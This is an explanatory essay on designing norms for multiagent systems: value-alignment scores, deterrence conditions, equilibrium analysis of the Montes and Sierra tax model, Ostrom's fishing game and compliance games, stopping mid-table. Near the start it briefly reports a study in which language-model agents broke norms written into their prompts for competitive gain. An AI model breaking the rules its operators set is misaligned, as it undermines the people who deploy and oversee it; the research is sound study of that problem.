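# How self-interested agents respond to norms designed for alignment

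## Norms, values and agents who can break rules

A multiagent system is a group of agents, usually computer programs but sometimes robots or people, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. The operator of such a system often can't control how the agents work inside, because other people build them, but can still set the rules. In the 1990s researchers began to design such rules, called norms or social laws, to keep teams of robots from getting in each other's way. More recently, some have set the more ambitious goal of choosing norms so that the society of agents promotes a moral value such as equality or fairness.

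Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, used a computer search to find the tax rules that would leave a small simulated society as equal as possible. Agents pay a share of their wealth into a common fund, the fund pays the money back out, and a few agents try to skip the payment at the risk of a fine. Montes and Sierra decide in advance which agents are evaders, and these agents always try to evade while the rest always pay, whatever the tax and the fine. A real taxpayer might compare the tax with the fine and the chance of being caught. Rates that work well on a population of mostly honest payers could then work badly, because some of those payers might start to evade.

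The general question is whether norms designed to promote a value still promote it when agents respond in their own interest. This question now also arises outside toy societies. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) wrote norms into the prompts of competing language model agents, and some of them broke the norms for competitive gain.

### Norms that agents can break

The research literature uses "norm" in two senses. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that spreads through a population without anyone ordering it, such as passing on the left in a corridor. A prescription is an obligation, prohibition or permission that an authority lays down. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, work with prescriptions, and "norm" has that sense from here on. It also covers numerical settings, such as a tax rate or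 the size of a fine. A normative system is the set of all norms in force, with every number filled in, so a 20% tax with a small fine and a 30% tax with a large one are different normative systems even though the rules have the same wording.

Norms of this kind are social and have no physical force, so a car can still exceed a speed limit. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) point out in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that an individual alone in an environment may have habits but cannot have norms, and that norms do not physically constrain the relations between individuals.

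The designer of a virtual environment can remove a forbidden action altogether, which a legislature mostly cannot. If the payment software deducts the tax before the money reaches the agent, the agent has no chance to evade it. Researchers call such a norm regimented. An enforced norm leaves the forbidden action available but attaches some chance of detection and a sanction. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, represent the agents' possible actions as a branching tree with a payoff at the end of each branch. Regimentation cuts off the branches that lead to a violation. Enforcement keeps those branches but changes the payoffs, so that taking one is possible but against the agent's interest. Their example is the duty to return library books on time. A library cannot regiment that duty, but it can charge a penalty and refuse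 to lend the offender any more books.

A regimented norm raises no problem of compliance because nobody can break it. Grossi and colleagues give a reason not to regiment every norm that could be regimented. Whoever writes a norm cannot foresee every circumstance, and if the norm is enforced instead, an agent in the situation can break it when following it would be absurd. But the effect of an enforced norm then depends on what the agents want and which violations they expect to go unpunished.

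### Scoring norms against a value

To search for the best norms a computer needs a number to maximise. The 2022 paper by Montes and Sierra builds one in a few steps. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment; in the tax case it lists how much wealth each agent has. A path is a sequence of states, starting from the initial one, that the system passes through as the agents act. The designer then spells out what the value means in this setting by writing a function f_v that gives every state a score between −1 (the state strongly opposes the value v) and 1 (it strongly promotes it). For equality, Montes and Sierra use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same, up to 1, when one agent owns everything:

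f_equality(s) = 1 − 2 · Gini(s)

A society with a Gini index of 0.3 therefore scores 0.4. The value alignment of a normative system N is the expected score of the state in which the system ends up when N is in force:

Algn(N, v) = E[ f_v( final state of a path under N ) ]

Nobody can list all the paths of a society with hundreds of agents, so in practice the designer runs the simulation many times for a fixed number of steps, scores the last state of each run and takes the average. The designer's problem is then to find

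N* = arg max Algn(N, v),

the normative system with the highest alignment among all those that the adjustable numbers allow. Any suitable optimisation method can do the searching.

This scoring method is consequentialist, meaning that only outcomes count. A tax scores no higher because its author intended it to promote equality. Montes and Sierra contrast their approach with earlier work by Serramià and colleagues, in which the designer specifies at the outset how far each norm supports each value and the computer takes this as given. Measuring outcomes seems better for studying self-interested agents, because the designer's initial specification would stay the same even if everyone began to cheat. However, the definition ignores what happens before the final state. Montes and Sierra mention the alternative of scoring every state along the path, which would matter if, for example, a society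 reached equality only after long hardship.

For agents who may break rules, the expectation is the important part of the formula, because it averages over paths and the norms alone do not determine which paths occur. Montes and Sierra state that the norms and the agents' way of making decisions together determine each step. Yet the notation Algn(N, v) includes only the norms and the value. The same normative system can score well with one population and badly with another, so a designer who reports a single number has assumed something about how the agents behave, even if the assumption is unstated.

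A designer cannot simply count violations instead, because everyone may obey a norm that produces a bad outcome. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that compliance rates do not show whether a system's norms and values agree, or whether agents comply out of conviction or fear of sanctions.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without a fine

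Game theory provides tools for predicting what self-interested agents will do under a given set of norms. Its basic concept is the strategy, a plan that specifies what an agent does in each situation, possibly depending on what has happened so far. In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2020) strictly separate strategies from norms. Agents choose their strategies but have no say in the norms, which the designer imposes. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents, A and B, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

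| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **A defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B cooperates, A gets 6 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. In both cases, defecting is A's best response, meaning the strategy that gives A the highest payoff given what B does. A strategy that is best whatever the others do is called dominant. Since the table is symmetric, defecting is dominant for B as well.

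A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Mutual defection is one, because an agent who switches to cooperation drops from 3 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because an agent who switches to defection rises from 6 to 9. Every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if agents may choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. A game may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium may be bad for every agent, as in this game, where both agents get 3 but would get 6 if they both cooperated.

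Economists express that complaint in terms of Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes some agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, but the other three outcomes are, including the one where A takes 9 and B gets nothing, so an efficient outcome can be unfair. The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that game-theoretic problems can keep a whole system from being aligned even when its agents share aligned values.

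Suppose a designer announces the norm "cooperate" with no sanction behind it. The value is prosperity, measured by the total payoff and scored from −1 for the lowest total in the table (6) to 1 for the highest (12). A simulation with obedient agents gives the norm an alignment of 1, while one with agents who play the Nash equilibrium gives the same norm an alignment of −1. But how much disobedience lowers alignment depends on the value. If the designer cares only about equality, mutual defection scores as well as mutual cooperation, since the two agents end up with equal amounts either way. Montes and Sierra found the same in the repeated version of the game, where two agents who always defect reach the highest possible alignment with equality.

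A sanction changes the game. Montes and Sierra left fines to future work in their 2020 paper, but for a single round the arithmetic is short. Say that the designer detects each defection with probability p and then takes a fine F from the defector. An agent facing a cooperator now expects 9 − pF from defecting, against 6 from cooperating. An agent facing a defector expects 3 − pF, against 0. Both comparisons come out in favour of cooperation under the same condition:

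pF > 3

Once the expected fine exceeds 3, cooperation is dominant. If the designer detects half of all defections, the fine must exceed 6. With a fine of 8, for example, the expected payoffs are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | −1, −1 |

Mutual cooperation is now the only Nash equilibrium, so neither agent defects or pays the fine. Alignment with prosperity is back at 1, even though both agents care only about their own payoffs.

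The general condition has the same form. Let G be what an agent gains by violating a norm instead of complying, S the size of the sanction, and p the probability that a violation actually leads to the sanction. The norm deters the agent when

p · S > G,

that is, when the expected sanction exceeds the gain from violating. Boella and van der Torre describe the other side of this inequality in their model of an attacker, an agent that violates norms only when it profits. Such an agent profits because the violation goes undetected, because no sanction follows, or because the sanction is smaller than the gain. In the formula, the first two reasons make p small and the last makes S small.

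In theory, a designer can make up for rare checks with heavy fines. If the designer detects one defection in ten, a fine above 30 is enough. But an agent cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the fine takes everything a defector earned in the round, and the chance of detection is still one half. An agent that defects against a cooperator then expects 4.5, which is less than the 6 from cooperating, so cooperation is the best response to cooperation. An agent that defects against a defector expects 1.5, which is more than the 0 from cooperating, so defection is still the best response to defection. The game now has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one in which both agents comply and one in which neither does. G depends on what the other agents do, and S may too. If the condition holds whatever the others do, compliance is dominant. If it holds only when the others comply, universal compliance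 is an equilibrium, but the agents may settle on a different one.

The inequality also settles a small disagreement about regimentation. In their 2022 paper, Montes and Sierra treat a regimented norm as the extreme case of an enforced one, with a detection probability of 1. Grossi and colleagues argue that even perfect enforcement differs from regimentation, because the agent can still choose to violate the norm. The Prisoner's Dilemma supports their view. With certain detection and a fine of 2, a lone defector keeps 7 after paying the fine, more than the 6 from cooperating. Certain detection prevents violations only if the sanction is large enough and the agents weigh the payoffs correctly.

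Grossi and colleagues warn against setting sanctions too high, because nothing then remains to deter an agent that has already violated a norm once. An agent that has lost everything to its first fine, for example, has no reason to avoid a second offence. The inequality also assumes that agents know p and S and maximise their expected payoff, which is doubtful for language models. Ye and Steinhardt write that the classical assumptions of rationality break down for these models, and they test the effect of enforcement experimentally instead of deriving it from a payoff table.

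## Alignment under fixed behaviour and alignment in equilibrium

A norm search returns a normative system N* and a score. A designer who then puts N* into force relies on an inference with four premises:

1. N* scored highest in simulation among all the candidates.
2. The function f_v captures what the value means in this setting.
3. The simulated environment matches the real one, with the same starting state and the same effects of each action.
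4. The agents will behave under N* as the simulated agents did.

The conclusion is that N* will be well aligned in use, and better aligned than the alternatives.

A designer can check the first premise by running the search again. The premises about the value and the environment are harder to check, but the designer can examine them before choosing any norms. The premise about behaviour can't yet be checked by observation, because nobody has seen these agents live under N*. Data collected under the current rules don't settle it, since people who pay a 20% tax may not pay a 70% one. The claim that N* beats the alternatives also requires the premise to hold for every candidate the search compared, including the extreme ones.

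The assumed behaviour can be mildly wrong, as when the designer assumes that 5% of agents cheat but 15% do. The error is more serious when the number of cheats depends on the norms. If the simulated agents follow any norms they are given, a search for the highest-scoring norms can select ones that real agents would refuse to follow, because the score doesn't penalise such norms.

### The tax model

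The tax model that Montes and Sierra published in 2022 contains enough detail to test the premise. It has 200 agents, each with a starting wealth drawn at random between 0 and 100. At every step the model ranks them by wealth and cuts the ranking into five segments of 40, from the poorest (segment 1) to the richest (segment 5). Four norms govern what happens next:

- The tax norm sets a rate for each segment, as a share of the agent's current wealth.
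- The redistribution norm divides the common fund, which first grows by 5%, among the segments. The 40 members of a segment split its share equally.
- The detection norm sets the probability, called catch, that the authorities detect an evader in a given step. Montes and Sierra cap it at one half, to imitate the difficulties of real tax authorities.
- The punishment norm sets the fine, between 0 and 100%, that a detected evader pays on top of the tax. Nobody pays more than they own.

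Ten of the agents are evaders. For the other 190, the tax is in effect a regimented norm.

The designer cares about two values. Equality uses the Gini index, as before. Fairness means here that evaders should end up poor:

f_fairness(s) = 2 · (share of evaders who are in the poorest segment) − 1

A combined score multiplies the two, with the sign adjusted so that two negative scores do not make a positive one. To find the best norms, Montes and Sierra used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a pool of candidates (100 here) and repeatedly recombines the better ones. They scored each candidate on 500 simulated runs of ten steps. The search found these systems:

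| | Best for equality | Best for fairness | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, segments 1 to 5 | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59% |
| Shares of the fund, segments 1 to 5 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10% |
| Catch | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With no taxes, the society stays as it started and scores 0.34 on equality and −0.59 on fairness, so each search improved substantially on this baseline.

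The equality norms tax everyone at similar rates, which takes more from the rich in absolute terms, and redistribute the money roughly evenly. They also let most evaders become the richest agents, and score −0.28 on fairness. Undetected evaders save money and rise into the top segments, so the fairness norms tax those segments heavily and send the proceeds to the middle, where most agents are honest. Hardly any money flows into or out of the poorest segment, so an evader who has dropped into it stays there. Montes and Sierra point out that the fairness norms also impoverish many law-abiding agents.

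They write that the fixed behaviour assumed for these numbers is a feature of this example only, and that the same method can handle agents that make decisions in complex ways. They left such agents out to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason and on the mix of types in the population.

### What self-interested taxpayers would do

Montes and Sierra report no run in which agents weigh the tax against the fine, but the published parameters are enough to work out by hand what such agents would do. The calculation below, which is not theirs, assumes that every agent knows the norms, looks one step ahead and is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average amount it will lose. It also assumes that the fine is a share of the agent's wealth.

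An agent with tax rate r loses r of its wealth by paying. If it evades, it loses nothing when the authorities miss it. When they catch it, it loses r plus the fine, or everything if that sum exceeds its wealth. The agent therefore complies if

r ≤ catch × min(1, r + fine),

which is the deterrence condition with the tax model's numbers in it. The money that comes back from the fund makes no difference to the choice. An agent recovers about 1% at most of whatever it pays in, whether as tax or as fine.

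Each cell below gives the tax rate, then the expected cost of evading, both as a percentage of the agent's wealth.

| Segment | Equality norms | Fairness norms | Combined norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (poorest) | 20 against 36: pays | 1 against 26: pays | 2 against 24: pays |
| 2 | 29 against 40: pays | 30 against 39: pays | 79 against 31: evades |
| 3 | 26 against 38: pays | 37 against 42: pays | 56 against 31: evades |
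| 4 | 35 against 42: pays | 72 against 45: evades | 65 against 31: evades |
| 5 (richest) | 27 against 39: pays | 66 against 45: evades | 59 against 31: evades |

The equality norms remain aligned in equilibrium. All five segments pay, and the ten evaders would too if they were self-interested instead of stubborn. Equality might rise a little above 0.95, since no evaders would get rich. The fairness score would then be undefined, because it depends on where the evaders are and there would be none.

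Under the fairness norms, 80 of the 200 agents evade. The poorest segment holds only 40 agents, so it can contain at most half of the evaders, and the fairness score is at most 0 instead of 0.93. Under the combined norms, 160 agents evade instead of 10. At most a quarter of them can be in the poorest segment, so fairness is −0.5 or lower. The combined score therefore cannot be positive, however equal the society is, although the search gave a score of 0.66. Agents move between segments over time, and some will evade at one step and pay at another. But the poorest segment always holds 40 agents, so these limits apply whether "evader" means someone who evaded at the last step or has ever evaded.

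Montes and Sierra mention that the fairness function would need changing if evaders outnumbered the places in a segment. A designer could rescale it, but the search would then have been optimising a different function, and it is not obvious what punishing evaders means in a society where four in five agents are evaders.

Within the model's limits, the designer cannot rescue these norms by adjusting the fine or the detection rate. Since catch cannot exceed one half and an agent can at worst lose everything, the expected loss from evading never exceeds 50% of its wealth. A risk-neutral agent taxed at more than 50% will therefore always evade. In the table, the segments that evade are exactly those taxed above 50%. Montes and Sierra also computed a fourth system, a compromise that maximises the lower of the two scores and reaches 0.74 on both. It taxes three segments at 58% or more, so 120 agents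 would evade and fairness could not exceed −0.33.

There is a complication about the fine. The 2022 paper has a detected evader pay the tax plus an "additional fraction", and Montes and Sierra wrote in 2021 of the evaded taxes plus an additional percentage. Neither wording makes clear what the percentage is a percentage of. If it is a share of the tax owed, a detected evader pays r × (1 + fine), and the tax rate cancels out of the comparison. An agent complies only if

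catch × (1 + fine) ≥ 1.

The left-hand side is 0.71 for the equality norms, 0.70 for the fairness norms and 0.55 for the combined norms, so everyone evades under all three. The cap makes evasion even cheaper when the payment would exceed the agent's wealth. Even the harshest setting in the model, a catch probability of one half and a fine of 100%, would only make agents indifferent between paying and evading. With 200 evaders, exactly a fifth are in the poorest segment at any time, which fixes the fairness score at −0.6. The effect on equality is harder to determine without a new simulation, because the authorities would collect from about 44% of agents, chosen at random, at each step. The equality norms therefore hold up under one reading of the fine but lose all compliance under the other, while the fairness and combined norms fail under both.

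The search produced such high rates because the honest agents in the simulation tolerate any rate. Taxing the top segments at around 70% is a good way to reach evaders who hide there, as long as their honest neighbours keep paying.

Assuming fixed behaviour also distorts the analysis of which norms matter. Montes and Sierra divide the credit for a system's alignment among its norms using the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that averages what each member adds across all possible combinations of the others. For equality, the tax norm gets 0.50, detection gets 0.07 and the fine gets 0.01. These values could lead a designer to scrap inspections, which would do little harm in a population where 95% pay regardless. But if the agents were self-interested, nobody would pay without inspections, so the fund would stay empty and equality would remain at its starting value of 0.34.

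All of this depends on what the agents are like. A risk-averse agent may pay where a risk-neutral one evades. Under the combined norms, an evader in segments 2 to 5 who gets caught loses everything, so an agent that would do anything to avoid ruin would pay even the 79% rate. An agent that looks further ahead might also hesitate to evade, since a ruined evader falls into the poorest segment, which receives 2% of the fund. The score of 0.66 could therefore hold in a sufficiently cautious population, but the designer can't tell from the score that it depends on that caution.

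### Deriving behaviour instead of assuming it

The alternative is to work out the agents' behaviour from the norms. That takes two further ingredients: a utility function for each agent, which says what it wants, and a solution concept, which says how agents with those wants will play. A normative system N and the utilities together define a game. Let σ(N) be the equilibrium that the solution concept picks out in that game. The alignment of N in equilibrium is then

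Algn_eq(N, v) = Σ_z P(z | N, σ(N)) · f_v(z),

where z runs over the possible final states and P is the probability of reaching each one when the agents play σ(N). It is the same expectation as before, except that the paths now come from agents who follow their own interest.

*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) computes alignment this way. Agents act on their utilities, which Montes treats as financial payoffs, and f_v only scores the result. The agents can therefore care only about money while the designer cares about equality. Montes also notes that the plain average is one of several options, and that a designer who fears rare but terrible outcomes could give them extra weight.

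In the one-step tax calculation, whether an agent pays depends on its own segment and not on what the others do, so there is a single equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma with confiscation and a one-half chance of detection has three equilibria, in which both agents cooperate, both defect, or each cooperates with probability one half. If confiscated money still counts towards the society's prosperity, their alignment scores are 1, −1 and 0 respectively. Alignment in equilibrium can therefore range from the best possible score to the worst under the same norms and the same agent preferences.

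A designer in this position can report the whole range of scores or quote the lowest as a guarantee. Quoting the highest would again require an assumption about behaviour, that the agents will settle on the equilibrium the designer prefers. Some arguments, for instance about which equilibrium a population would learn to play, can narrow the range.

An equilibrium may also fail to exist, for example when agents cannot randomise. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli, 2019) uses norms to address this case. A designer can always create an equilibrium by constraining what the agents can do, but the procedures for finding suitable constraints take doubly or even triply exponential time.

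### From written rules to a game

Computing alignment in equilibrium requires turning the norms into a game, which is slow and error-prone to do by hand for every proposed rule. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2023), in *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework (Extended Abstract)*, describe a way to automate this step. They build on the framework of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who looked for the elements common to all social interactions. In her framework, the physical environment, the attributes of the people involved and the rules shape an interaction. Only the rules can change in the short term.

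Montes, Osman and Sierra defined a language for writing these elements as a logic program, a set of facts and if–then statements from which a computer can draw conclusions. It has four types of rule. Boundary rules determine who may take part, position rules assign roles, choice rules list the actions open to each role, and control rules specify the effects of those actions, with probabilities if necessary. Every rule has a priority number. The default rules, with priority 0, describe the situation before anyone regulates it. When two rules conflict, the one with the higher priority applies, so a community can try out a new norm by adding it with a higher priority number, without rewriting the existing rules.

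Both kinds of norm fit this format. A designer regiments a prohibition by adding a choice rule, and enforces it by adding a control rule under which the prohibited action leads to punishment with some probability.

A program then builds the game. It reads the participants, their roles and the starting state, and uses the choice rules to determine what each agent can do. For every combination of actions, it uses the control rules to determine the next state, and it repeats this from each new state until the interaction ends. The result is an extensive-form game, a tree in which every branch is a possible course of events. The user attaches payoffs to the ends of the branches. AI4Europe's open-source library *ngames* builds the game this way. Its threshold setting excludes rules above a given priority, which makes it easy to compare the game with and without a proposed norm.

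The method solves the game backwards from the end. It finds a Nash equilibrium of each final stage, replaces that stage with the agents' expected payoffs, and moves back one stage, until it reaches the start. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the agents' plans are best responses at every point of the game, including points they never reach. This rules out empty threats, which an agent would not want to carry out when the moment came. Other models of decision-making can replace the Nash equilibrium, since the game itself does not depend on the choice of model.

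One example that Montes reprints is a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before and an added rule that nobody may defect three times in a row. The equilibrium is easy to find by hand because defecting always raises an agent's own payoff by 3 and lowers the other's by 6. Without the rule, both agents defect in every round and end with 9 each. The rule limits each agent to two defections, and in equilibrium each agent uses both and ends with 12. Prosperity, scored from −1 for the lowest possible total payoff (18) to 1 for the highest (36), rises from −1 to −0.33. A simulation with agents who always cooperate would have scored 1 with or without the rule, so it would not have shown any effect. This game has many equilibria too, because the agents don't care which two rounds they defect in, but all of them give the same score.

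### Two fishers and three sets of rules

The richest example is a fishing game that Ostrom and colleagues first analysed by hand in 1994. Two fishers, Alice and Bob, each set out from the shore for one of two fishing spots. The better spot gives a payoff of 10 and the other 5. If they choose different spots, each fishes in peace. If they meet, each decides whether to stay or to leave for the other spot, which reduces the payoff by 2. If both stay or both leave, they end up at the same spot and fight. The stronger fisher is more likely to win, and the loser's payoff is −6.

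Under these default rules, Montes, Osman and Sierra's analysis predicts violence about half of the time. Chance decides only who wins a fight, so fights in half of all plays must mean that the fishers themselves are randomising. A simplified case in which they are equally strong shows why they would. Once both have arrived at the better spot, they face these expected payoffs, with Alice's first:

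| | Bob stays | Bob leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays** | 2, 2 | 10, 3 |
| **Alice leaves** | 3, 10 | −2.5, −2.5 |

Each fisher wants to do the opposite of the other. If neither has a reason to be the one who gives way, both randomise, and each stays with a probability of 93%. Given these odds, each fisher leaving the shore heads for the better spot with a probability of 75%. Fights then break out in 51% of plays, and each fisher's expected payoff is about 4.5.

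The same rules also allow peaceful equilibria. If Alice always takes the better spot and would stand her ground, Bob does best to go straight to the other one. Alice then gets 10 and Bob gets 5, which is more than the 4.5 he could expect in the violent equilibrium. The prediction of violence therefore depends on the choice of equilibrium as well as on the rules. It seems reasonable for two strangers who have no way of settling who should yield, but poor for neighbours with an established custom.

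Under the first reform, "first in time, first in right", whoever reaches a spot first keeps it and the other must leave. Fighting stops, but both fishers now race for the better spot. The scores Montes reports imply that Alice is slower and wins about 38% of the races. She still races because she can expect about 5.7 from racing, compared with 5 from going directly to the lesser spot. Because the loser always has to travel to the other spot, the two together earn 13 instead of the 15 the spots are worth.

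The second reform is "first to announce, first in right". One fisher announces a spot before leaving the shore and has a guaranteed right to it if she goes there. If she goes elsewhere, the fishers are back to racing. In equilibrium, she announces the better spot and goes there, and the other fisher goes to the worse one. Nobody fights or races, so no effort is wasted. This division was already one of the peaceful equilibria under the default rules. The violent equilibrium disappears because the announcement settles who yields.

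Montes scored the three sets of rules on several values, including benevolence and achievement. Benevolence is 1 if an outcome involved neither a fight nor a race, and −1 otherwise. Achievement is Alice's payoff as a fraction of the most she could earn.

| | Default rules | First in time | First to announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | −0.02 | −1 | 1 |
| Alice's achievement | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1 |

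The rule that abolished violence has the worst benevolence score of the three, because the function scores a race no higher than a fight and the agents now race every time. A function that counted only fights would give the rule a 1. A designer who predicts behaviour correctly still has to define the value. Assuming fixed behaviour would have hidden the differences between the three sets of rules, since all of them would score 1 on benevolence if the simulated Alice always fished the better spot and the simulated Bob the other.

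The announcement rule also leaves the announcer with twice as much as the other fisher. In the original version, the announcer is chosen at random, so both fishers start with the same prospects. Montes later gave the role to Alice permanently.

These methods do not yet scale to a society like the one in the tax model. The time needed to build the game grows exponentially with the number of agents and rounds. Two fishers with two options each have four combinations of actions at every stage, whereas 200 taxpayers who can each pay or evade have 2^200, or about 10^60. Montes also reports that the rule language has not been combined with an automated search for norms. People wrote the fishing rules by hand, and the program only compared them. The search over tax systems could cover a vast range of norms because it held behaviour fixed, while the fishing analysis derived behaviour but covered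 only three sets of rules. A method that did both would have to find the best norms while accounting for how agents respond to each candidate.

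## Compliance as a game each agent plays

The first researchers to design norms for artificial agents assumed that every agent would obey them. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building with about a hundred mobile robots, programmed by many different people. No programmer could anticipate every encounter between robots, and negotiating each one on the spot would take too long. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore proposed social laws, restrictions that a designer fixes in advance, such as keeping to the right of a path. Each programmer obeys the laws and can rely on everyone else to do the same.

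The assumption is fairly harmless for keeping right, since a robot that drives on the left among robots that keep right will soon hit one. Another of their laws is more tempting to break. It requires robots that cannot sense one another, on a grid of n × n squares, to move constantly along one winding route that passes through every square. This prevents collisions and lets each robot reach any target within about n² steps. But on a 100 × 100 grid, a robot whose target is one square behind it has to travel 9,999 squares to get there. If few other robots are nearby, its programmer may well prefer to have it turn round.

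Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, conceded that the theory had neglected this problem, and that some laws might be irrational to follow if each agent has a different designer. Tennenholtz's solution assumes cautious agents, which judge a strategy by the worst payoff it can bring. A social law is stable for them if, as long as the other agent obeys, all permitted strategies guarantee the same payoff and no forbidden strategy guarantees more. Such a law can be stable even when an order that prescribes one action to each agent is not. In an invented example, two agents each show heads or tails. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. The winner gets 3 and the loser gets 1, but if either refuses to play, both get 0. If the designer prescribes a side to each agent, the loser gains by switching. A law that only forbids refusing is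 stable, because showing either side guarantees 1 and refusing guarantees 0.

In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) modelled the decision to comply as a game. They objected that earlier logical models were used to check whether a norm would achieve its objective if everyone obeyed, but left out what individual agents wanted. An agent deciding whether to comply has to consider whether it would benefit from the norm and whether the other agents will find it rational to comply.

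### From a graph of states to a choice

The model is a graph whose points are the possible states of the system and whose arrows, called transitions, lead from one state to the next. Each transition belongs to the agent that causes it, and only one agent moves at a time. In the running example, two agents want a single resource that they cannot use together. The system has two states, one in which agent 1 holds the resource and one in which agent 2 does. The holder can either keep the resource, which leaves the state unchanged, or pass it on, so each agent has two transitions and there are four in total. Either agent may start with the resource.

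A normative system is any set of forbidden transitions that leaves every state at least one permitted way out. If every agent complies, the system behaves as if the designer had deleted the forbidden transitions from the graph. If only some agents comply, only their forbidden transitions disappear.

Next, each agent has a ranked list of goals. Ågotnes and colleagues write these in Computation Tree Logic, a formal language for describing how a system may develop. Many courses of events can follow from a given state. A formula combines a claim about those courses ("in all of them" or "in at least one") with a claim about time ("always", "eventually" or "at the next step"). The formula A□A♦p, for example, means that at every point in every course of events, p is certain to be true then or later. Both agents in the example want to hold the resource as often and for as long as possible, so they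 have matching lists:

| Rank | Goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | No demand at all |
| 1 | I might get the resource at some point |
| 2 | There is a course of events in which getting it always remains possible |
| 3 | Events might reach a point from which I could hold it for ever |
| 4 | Whatever happens, getting it always remains possible |
| 5 | Events might reach a point from which I am certain to hold it for ever |
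| 6 | Whatever happens, I get it again and again |
| 7 | Whatever happens, I reach a point from which I could hold it for ever |
| 8 | I always hold it |

In the lecture *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ågotnes (2012) restated Goal 7 in the form used here and corrected two numbers in the original results.

An agent's utility is the rank of the highest goal that is certain to hold from every possible starting state. Without any norm, both agents have a utility of 4. Goal 6 is not certain because the other agent might keep the resource forever, but getting the resource always remains possible because the other agent could hand it over at any time. Utilities only rank outcomes for a single agent. They cannot meaningfully be added or compared between agents, so a designer who cares about equality cannot compute it from them. The designer has to state an objective about the states themselves,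 such as both agents getting the resource again and again.

The last step is the choice. Before the system starts running, each agent decides once whether to comply with the proposed normative system. An agent that declines need not break the norms at every opportunity; it simply keeps all its options. If C is the set of agents that comply, the payoff to agent i is

U_i(C) = u_i(system without the transitions forbidden to C) − u_i(original system),

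which is the improvement in the agent's utility compared with having no norm.

### A fair norm that agents have reason to break

The obvious norm for sharing is that whoever holds the resource must pass it on. If both agents comply, the resource goes back and forth, and both achieve goal 6 and gain 2. If only agent 1 complies, agent 2 is sure to receive the resource and may then keep it forever. Agent 2 would then achieve goal 7 and gain 3, while agent 1 stays at goal 4 and gains nothing.

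| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 does not** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer this norm to having none, but universal compliance is not a Nash equilibrium because either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by deviating alone.

The game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that an agent facing a defector does equally well by cooperating or defecting. A lone complier gets 0 and would still get 0 if it stopped complying, so it has no reason to stop. The other agent has no reason to start, because its payoff would drop from 3 to 2. The two outcomes in which exactly one agent complies are therefore equilibria, and so is the one in which neither does. The model doesn't determine which of the three the agents will reach, but none of them assures sharing.

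A lone complier loses nothing, even though it hands the resource to someone who may never return it, because the goals must be certain in every course of events, including those in which the agent itself gives the resource away for no reason. The ranks therefore give an agent no credit for being able to keep what it has. Suppose instead that the agents care about the share of time they hold the resource, that each is equally likely to start with it, and that an agent who does not comply always keeps it. Two compliers then get half the time each. If only one complies, it gets nothing in the long run and the other agent gets everything. If neither complies, whoever starts with the resource keeps it, so each expects half. The fair norm fails on this measure too, and more decisively, because not complying is now strictly better whatever the other agent does, and the only equilibrium is that nobody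 complies.

### Testing the definition on all eight norms

Ågotnes and colleagues call a normative system a Nash implementation if universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium of its compliance game. They exclude the empty set of prohibitions because everyone trivially complies with it. The term comes from mechanism design, in which a designer chooses the rules of a game so that the desired outcomes are equilibria. They think a normative system that is not a Nash implementation is unlikely to succeed.

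The resource example allows exactly eight non-empty sets of prohibitions, each small enough to treat as a single norm. Ågotnes and colleagues published the utilities that result if both agents comply with each norm, but discussed stability only for the fair norm. Their table is enough to test the other seven, because if one agent deviates, the prohibitions the other still follows are always another norm in the table or no norm at all. The calculation below uses the two corrected numbers, but the original ones give the same results. A dash means the norm does not restrict that agent.

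| Norm | Utilities if both comply | Agent 1's utility if it deviates | Agent 2's utility if it deviates | Nash implementation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 must pass it on | 4, 7 | 4 | – | Yes |
| Agent 2 must pass it on | 7, 4 | – | 4 | Yes |
| Both must pass it on | 6, 6 | 7 | 7 | No |
| Agent 1 must keep it | 5, 0 | 4 | – | Yes |
| Agent 2 must keep it | 0, 5 | – | 4 | Yes |
| Agent 1 must pass it on, agent 2 must keep it | 0, 7 | 0 | 7 | Yes |
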